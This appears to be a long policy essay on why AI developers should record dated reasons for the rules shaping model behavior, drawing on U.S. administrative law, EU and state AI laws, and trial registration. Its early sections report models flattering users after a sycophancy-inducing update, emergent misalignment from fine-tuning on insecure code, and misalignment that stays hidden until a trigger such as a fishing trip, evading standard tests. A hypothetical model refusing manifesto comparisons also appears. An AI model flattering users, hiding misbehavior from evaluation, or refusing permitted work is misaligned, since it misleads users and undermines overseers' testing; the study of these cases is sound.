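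Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of 20 percent comes from eight questions that the team picked afterward because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing a secure-code and an insecure-code version of each. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in all four model families it tested. The two results are roughly consistent, because the two open models in the 2026 study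 also have more than 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, but was not yet measurably more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. Emergent misalignment appeared in seven runs, and in five of them stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long, and no longer an unforeseen risk.

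The excuse "nobody could have known" may stop being valid once an effect has been published. Few people would have predicted in 2024 that training a model on bad code could lead it to praise Nazis, but a developer that trains on bad code today and doesn't check for such effects has ignored a published warning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, in response to the test questions alone, could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. If such predictions become reliable, developers will less often be able to say that a result was unforeseen.

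For now, developers can't predict how narrow training will go wrong just from knowing that it can. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues also report that researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads, and that measured rates change with the questions, the grader and the cutoff score.

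A developer can also test a model honestly and miss its misbehavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent when they asked it to format its answers as Python text, which resembled the training examples. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but misbehaved 8.7 percent of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

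A company could truthfully record that such a model had passed its tests, which would be a real reason for releasing it but not for what it does on fishing trips.

These researchers deliberately chose harmful examples, which developers seldom do. The best-documented case of an unwanted trait in a widely used product began with a much more ordinary choice.

### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. It praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

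When OpenAI grades a model's answers in training, it combines several scores, or reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

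The company then tested the new version. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users who try the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, who talk to a model to see how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

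By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that staff called the new version HH. Four employees said the A/B test showed that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. Three said that, before the release, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss the sycophancy problem.

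This last detail is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. Both could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results. But if the people who approved the release knew that colleagues were worried about sycophancy in particular, the flattery was closer to a foreseen side effect than to an accident. OpenAI admits that staff had discussed the general risk for some time.

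### Which choices had reasons

People at OpenAI made several choices that led to the flattery or responded to it.

| Choice or result | Reason | Where the reason appears |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding thumbs-up answers | A thumbs-down usually signals a problem | OpenAI's account of 2 May |
| Releasing the update despite the testers' doubts | Users in the A/B test liked it | The same account, and employees' statements to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
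| Withdrawing the update | The model was too agreeable | OpenAI's release notes of 29 April |
| Restoring the March version instead of an older one | To keep gains in math, science and coding | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| The flattery itself | None | The company's model specification discouraged it |

OpenAI published the first two reasons only after the trouble started. Its release notes of 25 April mentioned memory, problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, but not the new reward signal or the testers' doubts. Outsiders therefore can't use a document from that date to confirm why the company released the update. The later account is still fairly believable, because a company inventing a defense probably wouldn't reveal that it had overruled its own testers.

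The account of 2 May was OpenAI's second. Three days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison called this first post "relatively thin", although he thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all (Willison (2025)).

The two explanations are compatible. Thumbs-up ratings are short-term feedback, so the second explanation partly fills in the first. But the first described only a mistake in training, and a reader would have assumed that nobody noticed the problem before release. The second added a mistake in judgment, since some people had noticed something and the company went ahead anyway. OpenAI therefore needed to fix more than its training, because a better reward signal would not help much if managers still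 ignored their testers whenever users seemed happy. In the second post, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

### A cause is not a justification

Most of what OpenAI published about the flattery explained what caused it. OpenAI didn't offer a justification, meaning a reason to think the model *should* behave that way. The Chenery rule is about justifications, and extending it to causes would be a mistake. Nobody at OpenAI could have written down on 25 April why the update would turn out sycophantic, because they had not yet investigated.

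A later case shows how much a company can learn by taking its time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. They found the source only after GPT-5.4 came out the following March. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of those that mentioned goblins.

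OpenAI then looked at the reward signal it had designed to encourage this personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The company had rewarded these answers only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit spread to the model's other answers. OpenAI thinks it reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's answers as training examples.

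OpenAI gave this explanation about five months after the discovery, and it is more useful than anything the company could have said in November. Other people can examine a causal claim without knowing what anyone was thinking. OpenAI has removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so the behavior of later models will be a rough test of whether it found the right cause. The company published no comparable figures about the sycophancy update, so its explanation of that update is less certain.

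Suppose OpenAI had instead announced in April 2026 that it had added the goblins to make science more fun. The explanation would have sounded plausible, because its instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language. But nobody had asked for goblins, and OpenAI admits that it rewarded them unknowingly. The announcement would have been a post hoc rationalization, and readers should reject it even if they like the goblins. If the staff had grown fond of them, the company could have said, "We didn't intend this, but we're keeping it because people enjoy it." That would have been a new decision with its own date, like Mayorkas's October memorandum.

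A causal account can still mislead in two ways. It can stop too early, as OpenAI's first post did when it described the training mistake but left out the decision to release. It can also include an unsupported claim about intent. "We didn't mean this to happen" describes what people had in mind, just as "the aim was accuracy" does, so it needs evidence from the time. OpenAI had some for the flattery, since its published specification included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

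In its release notes for February 2026, OpenAI gave separate explanations for a deliberate change and an accidental one. Some of its models work on a problem before they answer, and users can choose how long. The company wrote that on 10 January it had shortened the time for two of these settings because users preferred faster responses, and had shortened it for a third by accident. It defended the deliberate change and reversed the accidental one.

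### Asking the model why it did it

If a user had asked GPT-4o in late April 2025 why it kept praising her, its answer would have been no better evidence than Grok's apology, and training had pushed the model toward pleasing her. Even if the model could report accurately on its internal workings, it would be describing a cause of the praise rather than OpenAI's reason for it. The developer's reason is what the people with authority over the rewards and the release had in mind, and those people were in a position to consider and reject alternatives.

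An AI system can still help find a cause. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers from the model's training that mentioned goblins with answers that didn't. The evidence was the scores those answers had received, which staff could check for themselves.

### When leaving a behavior alone needs a reason

A developer that learns of an unintended behavior can choose whether to keep it. American courts have struggled with a similar problem when an agency does nothing.

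In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the FDA to take action over the use of the drugs in executions, and the FDA refused. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. He reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge which ones deserve its limited resources, and that an agency that does nothing is generally not using its power against anyone. According to ELR's summary of the case, *Heckler v. Chaney*, Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but thought the presumption far too broad. He would have let courts review such refusals in the usual way, and expected most to be upheld.

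Courts ask for more when someone formally petitions an agency to make a rule. In *Massachusetts v. E.P.A.* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held that the agency could decline only if it found that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. In practice, this duty is light. Fed Circuit Blog's *McKinney v. Collins* quotes challengers who complain that courts defer so much to these refusals that they are "essentially unreviewable". Biber (2008), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, calls the law on agency inaction "often doctrinally incoherent", so that law doesn't give developers a ready-made standard.

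Rehnquist's point about resources applies to developers too, because a large model has too many behaviors for any company to write down a reason for tolerating each one. But his other point doesn't apply. The FDA was declining to police how prisons used drugs made by others, whereas a developer that leaves a behavior alone keeps supplying it to its own users, which is more like an agency keeping one of its own rules in force.

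It therefore seems fair to treat keeping a behavior as a decision once someone with the power to change it knows about it and has had a reasonable time to act. How much justification the company needs should depend on how the behavior affects people. For a harmless quirk, one sentence is enough. When OpenAI first measured the goblins, it concluded that they were not common enough to be especially alarming. That was a good reason to leave them alone in November, but it became weaker as the goblins became more common.

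A more serious example is OpenAI's decision to replace the flattering update with a version it knew had a milder form of the same fault. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored to keep the gains in math, science and coding.

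Better math was a real reason, and it may have been good enough for a few weeks while staff worked on a fix. But OpenAI didn't mention the trade-off in either of its posts. In both, it told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behavior or responses. That may have been true compared with HH, but it gave users no hint that the problem remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The report doesn't establish how many of them used the March version or whether it caused their crises. Still, when the possible harm is this serious, a company should be able to say who decided to accept the risk, why, and for how long.

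The head of the team behind the manifesto refusals has an easier problem. When she learns on 10 March that the medical reward has made the model avoid politics, she doesn't need to understand the cause that evening. She could write, "Retraining will take three weeks, and a quick change to the system prompt might weaken the medical safeguards, so we'll accept the refusals until 31 March." This would be a contemporaneous reason for keeping the refusals until then, even though nobody had a reason for creating them.

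If she writes nothing, the company will still have to explain why it kept the refusals after 10 March, just as it would if its managers had left an unauthorized edit in place. Nobody at the company knew about the refusals on 5 March, so it owes a customer who ran into one that day an explanation of what caused it and why the company's tests missed it.

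## What records would show a developer's original reasons

A note like the one the team's head could write on 10 March helps the company only if someone can later find it, understand it and trust its date. American courts have dealt with a similar problem since 1971, when the Supreme Court told them to review an agency's decision using the documents the agency had when it decided. AI developers have no comparable duty, although some recent AI laws require them to write down a few of their reasons.

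### From affidavits to the whole record

In the late 1960s the Department of Transportation agreed to help pay for a six-lane highway through Overton Park, a 342-acre park in Memphis, Tennessee. The highway would have destroyed 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Congress had prohibited federal spending on roads through parks unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The department announced its approval of the route in April 1968 and of the final design in November 1969, but it did not explain either time why the road could not go around the park.

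Residents and conservation groups sued. For the lawsuit, the government's lawyers prepared affidavits (sworn written statements) that the Secretary of Transportation had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. Two lower courts accepted the affidavits and refused to let the challengers question a former highway official.

Justice Thurgood Marshall's 1971 opinion in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* rejected affidavits written for the lawsuit as after-the-fact rationalizations. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review "the whole record", and the affidavits were not part of it. The record existed, but nobody had given it to the courts, so the trial judge now had to examine everything that had been before the Secretary of Transportation when he decided.

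Marshall thought the documents might still not show what the Secretary had considered. In that case the judge could ask officials to testify, which courts usually avoid. If the officials had made findings when they decided, a challenger would need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the judge could question them. The Secretary could instead write his findings now, but the judge would have to read them critically because they came late. Justice Hugo Black would have sent the whole case back to the Secretary, because he saw no sign that anyone had tried to obey Congress.

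A developer could have the same trouble even with a full archive. It might keep the February test results, every draft of the manifesto rule and the access log, yet have no sentence connecting the tests to the rule. An outsider would know what evidence was available to the team, but not whether the team relied on it.

### Who puts the record together

An agency compiles its own record. Recommendation 2013-4 of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, covers general rules that agencies make after inviting public comments. It advises agencies to start the file no later than the day they publish a proposed rule and to put a named custodian in charge. If someone sues, an official certifies the contents and gives the court an index.

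The file should contain whatever the agency "considered". ACUS explains that a document counts as considered if someone with real responsibility for the rule read it to judge whether it mattered. Staff need not include everything they came across "while rummaging through a file drawer", but they may not leave out a relevant document because they disagreed with it or decided not to rely on it.

This definition would suit a developer well. If the manifesto team read a colleague's memo arguing that a warning would be enough, the file should include that memo even though the team rejected it, but not a news article that somebody merely had open in another window.

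Courts presume that an agency's record is complete. *Deliberating the Administrative Record and Deliberative Materials* distinguishes two ways to challenge the record. A motion to complete it requires clear evidence that the agency considered a document and left it out. A motion to supplement it would add material the agency never considered, which courts allow only in narrow circumstances.

The National Law Review's *Going Beyond* reports that the great majority of courts have declined to apply Marshall's exception for bad faith, and describes a case in which one did. The Department of the Interior had refused to let three tribes turn a greyhound track into a casino, citing local opposition. The tribes pointed to unexplained delays, to contacts among rival tribes, lobbyists and White House staff, and to a draft staff report that favored them. The judge at first would not look beyond the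 record because the tribes had not proved misconduct. She later decided that a challenger can hardly be expected to prove misconduct before seeing the evidence of it, and required only facts that raise "suspicions that defy easy explanations".

That threshold seems sensible for an auditor too. She could accept a developer's file as complete until something specific suggests it isn't, such as a test report that refers to an earlier test missing from the file.

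### Drafts and internal advice

Courts have disagreed most about drafts, recommendations and internal debate, which lawyers call deliberative documents. These documents are often the best evidence of why an official made a decision, but agencies argue that staff will give less candid advice if they expect it to be read in court. The law also recognizes a deliberative process privilege for such documents.

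The question reached the Supreme Court in the DACA litigation. The government's record of Elaine Duke's decision contained fourteen documents, totaling 256 pages. *In re United States* (2017), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, notes that all the documents were already on the internet and that 192 of the pages were court opinions. The trial judge ordered the government to add everything Duke had seen, however briefly, along with her questions to advisers and their answers. His order also covered the DACA material considered by anyone in the government who had advised her. The appeals court let the order stand.

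The Supreme Court's *In re United States* (2017) set aside the appeals court's ruling without settling the main question. The justices thought the government had serious arguments that parts of the order were too broad. They told the trial judge to decide first whether courts could review Duke's decision, and only then to consider narrower additions to the record. Breyer (2017) had dissented when the Court paused the case less than two weeks earlier, objecting to the government's position that judges must rely only on the documents the government had selected.

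Two appeals courts have since sided with the agencies. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that deliberative documents are generally not part of the record. *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (Hurwitz, 2024) adopted the same rule for the Ninth Circuit in a dispute over a plan to cut diseased trees near an Oregon lake. An environmental group wanted the Forest Service's internal documents, or at least a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and why it was withheld. Judge Andrew Hurwitz reasoned that courts review a decision based on the reasons the agency gave, so the discussion that preceded them is usually irrelevant. A judge may still check whether a document is deliberative, and may order a privilege log if there are signs of bad faith. The privilege for deliberative documents does not cover facts the agency relied on.

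Judge Marsha Berzon and three colleagues thought this let agencies "sanitize the record". In a statement published with Hurwitz's opinion, she pointed out that people can't complain about a missing document if they don't know it exists. She gave the example of a federal land agency that left out 6,000 to 8,000 emails without checking whether any were deliberative. The mistake came to light only because a judge ordered a log. She also argued that Marshall's reluctance to probe officials' minds concerned testimony given afterward, not documents that already existed when the officials made their decision.

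The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 13 January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries*. Trial judges can still question whether records labeled deliberative really are. In *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, issued in a lawsuit over canceled health research grants, Young (2025) allowed the challengers' request for the forms used to cancel the grants, writing that "'Guidance' is not 'deliberation.'" He also allowed their request about the use of AI, but for the time being refused their request for metadata, the hidden data that can show when someone created or edited a file.

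Hurwitz's reasoning works if the court only wants to know whether the stated reason is good enough. It works badly if someone suspects the reason was false, because the evidence is probably in the messages he would leave out. Berzon used the census case to make this point.

Someone checking a developer usually wants to know both things, so the company should keep its drafts and messages about a value rule, but it need not publish them. If any message could become public, staff would discuss the difficult questions by telephone. A reasonable compromise is to summarize the rejected options and the disagreements in the record, keep the underlying messages private, and give an auditor a list of them. The company could mark on that list which messages it is withholding as legal advice.

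### What AI laws already require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to record the reasons for a model's behavior. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation about it. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, and some open-source models are exempt. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the model is designed to optimize for. The company must give the documentation to EU or national authorities on request but doesn't have to publish it.

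Some value rules probably fall under this wording. OpenAI's decision to reward answers that users had given a thumbs-up looks like a key design choice, since it changed what the model was learning to do. The manifesto rule is a doubtful case. If it is only a sentence in the system prompt, it isn't part of the model's design or training, and even if the team trained it in, it would be one of a great many rules. The Annex also sets no deadline for recording the rationale, so a developer could write it shortly before launch, when the people who made the choice have forgotten their reasons.

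The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Its documentation form has an entry for how and why the developer made key design choices in training, with a recommended length of about 200 words. Companies that sign this part of the code promise to keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market, and to protect them from unintended changes. A regulator could therefore see whether the stated reasons had changed between versions.

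The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Under it, a company's report to the EU's AI Office should include the model specification, the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt. The report would therefore include the wording of the manifesto rule. But the chapter requires the company to justify only its conclusion about whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, so the company wouldn't have to say why the rule exists.

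California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If developers materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

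This duty requires public reasons for a change, but it doesn't cover the manifesto rule. The 30-day limit also leaves time to come up with a reason after the change. A company could change its framework on 3 March, hear the criticism, and think of its justification on 1 April. Requiring the company to write the justification before the change takes effect, and to publish it within 30 days, would close this gap without forcing anyone to publish sooner.

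Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits, and an auditor can ask to see internal records that the publication duties don't make public. But an auditor reviewing safety practices has no particular reason to ask why a chatbot won't compare manifestos.

| Source of the duty | Reasons it covers | Who can read them | Does it reach the manifesto rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Key design choices | Authorities, on request | Doubtful |
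| EU code, documentation form | Key choices in training | Authorities, on request | Only if the team trained it in, and probably not even then |
| EU code, safety chapter | Why systemic risks are acceptable | The AI Office | The wording, but not the reason |
| California SB 53 | Changes to a catastrophic-risk framework | Everyone | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety practices | The auditor | No |

A rule against helping people make biological weapons is both a value rule and a safety measure, so several of these duties could apply to it. The duties mostly don't cover rules about politics, religion, sex or flattery.

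### What developers already publish

Developers publish some of this information voluntarily. OpenAI issues dated versions of its model specification, with comments that explain some of the rules. Anthropic's constitution explains the thinking behind many of its principles, and the company posts dated system prompts for its Claude apps. The history of xAI's published prompts let outsiders find the line about politically incorrect claims and see when the company added and removed it.

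These documents are good evidence of what a rule was and when it changed. Independent archives often keep copies of public web pages, so a company would struggle to alter an old version unnoticed. But the documents seldom record who made a decision, what evidence the decision-makers had, which alternatives they rejected or who disagreed.

They also tend to give reasons for broad principles rather than for particular settings. Suppose the developer's specification tells the model to be fair to all political parties because people of every opinion use it. That reason could support either declining to compare manifestos or comparing them carefully, so the customer with the voter guide still wouldn't know why the team chose a refusal over a warning.

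Developers could often record the missing sentence in a change log with little effort. The tools programmers use to track changes already have a place for a short message with each one. A message that gives the reason, such as "Decline manifesto comparisons: 31 errors in 200 test quotations", takes about as long to type as "Update prompt".

### A minimum record for one value rule

A one-sentence record isn't quite enough for an important rule. The table below lists eight proposed entries, filled in for the manifesto rule, using the version of the story where a committee of Ann, Bill and Carol decides.

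| Entry | Manifesto rule |
|---|---|
| Text and version | "Decline to compare political parties' manifestos. Offer links to the originals." System prompt, version 41 |
| Who decided | Ann, Bill and Carol, by two votes to one |
| Options rejected | Compare with a warning; compare only passages that the user pastes in; wait three weeks for retraining |
| Evidence seen | February test report: 31 errors in 200 quotations, most of them one party's promise given to another. We haven't tested whether a warning helps |
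| Reasons | The error rate is above the 10 percent limit we set in January, and a warning wouldn't tell users which quotation is wrong |
| Dissent | Bill thinks a warning would be enough |
| Expected effects | Some voter guides will stop working. The rule also saves computing time, but we wouldn't keep it for that alone |
| Date | Adopted 3 March at 2:10 p.m.; record finished at 2:40 p.m.; rule live at 4 p.m. |

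The record fits on one page, and it would settle several disputes from April. If the company mentions a possible lawsuit on 22 April, anyone can see that the committee didn't give that reason. If the company claims that everyone supported the rule, Bill's recorded dissent contradicts it. The customer can see from the entry on computing time that better quotations really should change the company's mind.

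Companies may be reluctant to write down rejected options because critics can quote them, but those options make the reason much easier to test. The regulators in the airbag case lost partly because they had left out one such option. The admission that nobody tested a warning is also awkward for the company, but useful to a customer who wants to propose one.

Not every change needs all eight entries. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) addresses a similar problem for AI systems that government agencies use in their decisions. It would add to the administrative record a "Model and System Dossier" that documents each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. It would also require an agency to go through a new procedure when an update in effect amends the rule the system applies. A developer could draw a similar line, writing a full record when a change alters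 what the model will do for users on some subject and a one-line message when it corrects the spelling of a prompt.

Caputo's example of a recent change to an American air-quality limit is also a good reason to keep records short. The change took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page introduction. If recording the manifesto rule took even a week, the team would probably stop recording small rules, or stop fixing them.

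### A complete form can still be false

Brandes proposes a more demanding test for records of this kind. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also describe the decision truthfully. Brandes derives ten questions from these requirements, and the eight entries above cover most of them. The entries don't cover where to send a challenge or what has to remain true for the decision to stand.

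The last of these deserves a ninth entry. For the manifesto rule it might read, "We will test again on 7 April and drop the rule if the error rate is 10 percent or lower." The committee would then have decided what would change its mind before it knew which customers would complain. None of Brandes's ten questions is directly about rejected options, which seems a mistake for decisions that are mainly a choice between policies.

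To test what software can check, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 defective versions, each with one fault. A basic format check caught all 51 versions that lacked a required part. It caught none of the other 113, which included versions where the part was present but a field that needed an answer was empty. It even accepted a record with no claim, rule or reason in it. Additional checks caught the remaining faults, but Brandes had designed them to do so, and the results don't show how often real records have such faults.

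Brandes also constructed two records that passed every check. Brandes rewrote the first to make a disputed decision look unanimous, which a reader could discover only by comparing the record with a log kept by somebody else. The second was truthful, but the decider had misapplied the rule and reached the wrong decision. A reader could find that error by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence.

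A customer could check the manifesto record in the same way. Thirty-one errors in 200 quotations is 15.5 percent, which is above the limit of 10. If the committee had set the limit at 20 percent in January, she could point out that its own evidence didn't justify the rule. But if the testing team had found 11 errors and someone typed 31, she would need the original test results to catch the mistake. So the company should keep whatever the record cites, preferably where the people who made the decision can't edit it.

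### Proving when the record was written

The date written in a record does not prove when the record was made. Brandes includes a check that flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision, but the check relies on times that someone entered. Change logs have the same weakness, because Git, the most widely used version-control program, lets the person who makes a change set its date.

A company can publish a hash of a record to prove that the record existed by that date, without revealing what it says. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash.

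On 3 March the company would add a long random number to its record, calculate the hash and publish it somewhere it can't later alter, such as a newspaper notice or an independent timestamping service. On 22 April it could give the customer the record and the random number. If she calculated the hash herself and it matched the published one, she would know that the record had existed in exactly that form by 3 March. Without the random number, a reporter who suspected that the note read "manifestos: decline, bad quotes" could check by hashing that sentence and comparing the result with the published hash.

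The hash proves only that the record existed by 3 March. The committee may have decided on 1 March and composed its reasons over the next two days, or may never have read the record. The record could also be deliberately false, since a hash doesn't verify what a document says.

The company could also prepare three records, one citing accuracy, one legal risk and one political neutrality, publish a hash of each, and in April reveal whichever looked best. To prevent this, it could number its value rules and publish exactly one hash for each version. If every record also contained the hash of the one before, nobody could later insert or remove a record without changing all the hashes that followed. The company could still refuse to reveal an embarrassing record, since nobody else can read a record from its hash.

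Giving the record to an auditor solves that last problem. She would note when it arrived, refuse a second version for the same date, and still have a copy if the company claimed to have lost the record. She could also tell the public whether the explanation of 22 April matched the record without publishing Bill's name or the details of the tests. But outsiders would have to trust her, and the company probably pays her. If she published the hash on the day she received the record, they would at least not have to take her word for the date.

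### What clinical trials suggest

Medical researchers have had a similar problem with reasons chosen after seeing the results. A trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they can choose their main outcome afterward, they can report that one. Trial registration is meant to stop this by making them name the main outcome in a public, dated register before they begin.

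Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the American trial register ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent).

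Registration probably explains some of that fall, but the comparison can't show how much. Heart patients were also getting better ordinary care by then, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry sponsorship and the use of placebos, and found that neither accounted for the change.

A developer facing a complaint is like the researcher with 20 outcomes. Unless it recorded its reasons in March, it can look through accuracy, cost, legal risk and neutrality for the one that sounds best in April. The comparison is limited because a trial has a measurable result, while people who agree on the error rate can still disagree about whether accuracy justifies the manifesto rule.

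Registration also hasn't stopped researchers from changing the outcomes they report. Brandes cites one study that found differences between the registered and published main outcomes in 31 percent of adequately registered trials. Another project found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of 67 trials in five leading journals. Others could catch these changes because the register is public. With private records, the auditor would have to compare each later explanation with the original and publish how often the two differ.

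## How a duty to record reasons can be gamed

If staff write the original record with an auditor in mind, she will find no difference when she compares it with the company's later explanation. Staff can leave out the real reason or hide it among several others, and a hash of the record will show only that they wrote it promptly. They can also discuss the real reason by telephone, in messages that delete themselves, or in emails copied to a lawyer so that the company can claim privilege.

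### Advice that works for honest and dishonest officials

Flesch (2022), in *Honesty in Reason*, draws three lessons from the census case for agencies that want to avoid a finding of pretext. An agency should describe its record honestly and use its own expertise before asking another agency for help. It should also state at least two reasons, because Wilbur Ross gave only one and had no other when it failed.

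She contrasts two cases on the last point. The Secretary of the Interior gave a single reason for rejecting an agreement between Indian tribes and oil and gas companies. A federal appeals court found the reason pretextual and ordered the decision reversed, without giving him another chance to explain it. The Federal Communications Commission gave at least three reasons for punishing broadcasters over brief swearing, which together persuaded the Supreme Court that the agency believed in its new policy.

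Flesch's advice is for honest officials, who often do have several reasons, but an official with something to hide can follow much of it too. He can add a second reason he doesn't care about, and make his requests by telephone to avoid leaving records like those Ross's staff left. Flesch warns that agencies may use extra documents to "dress up their true motivations in technocratic terms", and cites research by Thomas McGarity and Wendy Wagner on political appointees who manipulate science to justify deregulation.

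Courts have sometimes accepted very weak additional reasons. In *Can Agencies Lie?*, Thorlin (2021) mentions a 1985 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a rule on an alternative rationale, even though it mocked the agency's analysis as a "make-weight" by someone who didn't know what he was talking about. Thorlin concludes that before the census ruling, agencies could avoid most scrutiny for pretext "without much effort".

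Suppose the team adopts the manifesto rule because an executive fears the governing party. The team knows that an auditor will read its note, so it lists misquotation, legal risk, computing costs and political neutrality as its reasons. If a customer disproves one, the team can still rely on the other three. A manager also asks the testing team to count misquotations, but not to check whether a warning would help. Every number in the test report is true, but the manager chose the question so that the answer would support a refusal.

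The auditor can still ask which of the four reasons would have been enough on its own and what the manager asked the testers to find out. Flesch suggests that challengers look for unusual uniformity and specificity. If the legal, testing and product teams all recommended a refusal on the same day in nearly the same words, someone may have written the recommendation for them.

### Google's missing chats

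In *United States v. Google* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, and described how hard the company had tried not to leave evidence. A training program called Communicate with Care taught employees to assume that regulators and courts might read what they wrote, to avoid certain antitrust terms, and to send sensitive emails to a lawyer. Employees often copied in lawyers when they didn't want legal advice, and Google at first withheld as privileged thousands of documents that it later had to hand over.

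Google's chat system also deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Google left that choice to employees even when it had a legal duty to keep their messages. It changed this only in February 2023, more than two years after the Justice Department sued.

Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went to avoid a paper trail. But he declined to impose the sanctions the government wanted, because they would not have changed his conclusion that Google had broken the law. He said he did not condone the deletions and warned that Google might not avoid sanctions next time.

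He could manage without the chats because the case depended mainly on Google's market share and its contracts with companies such as Apple, and that evidence had survived. But someone who wants to know why a company adopted a rule may have no other evidence if the messages are lost.

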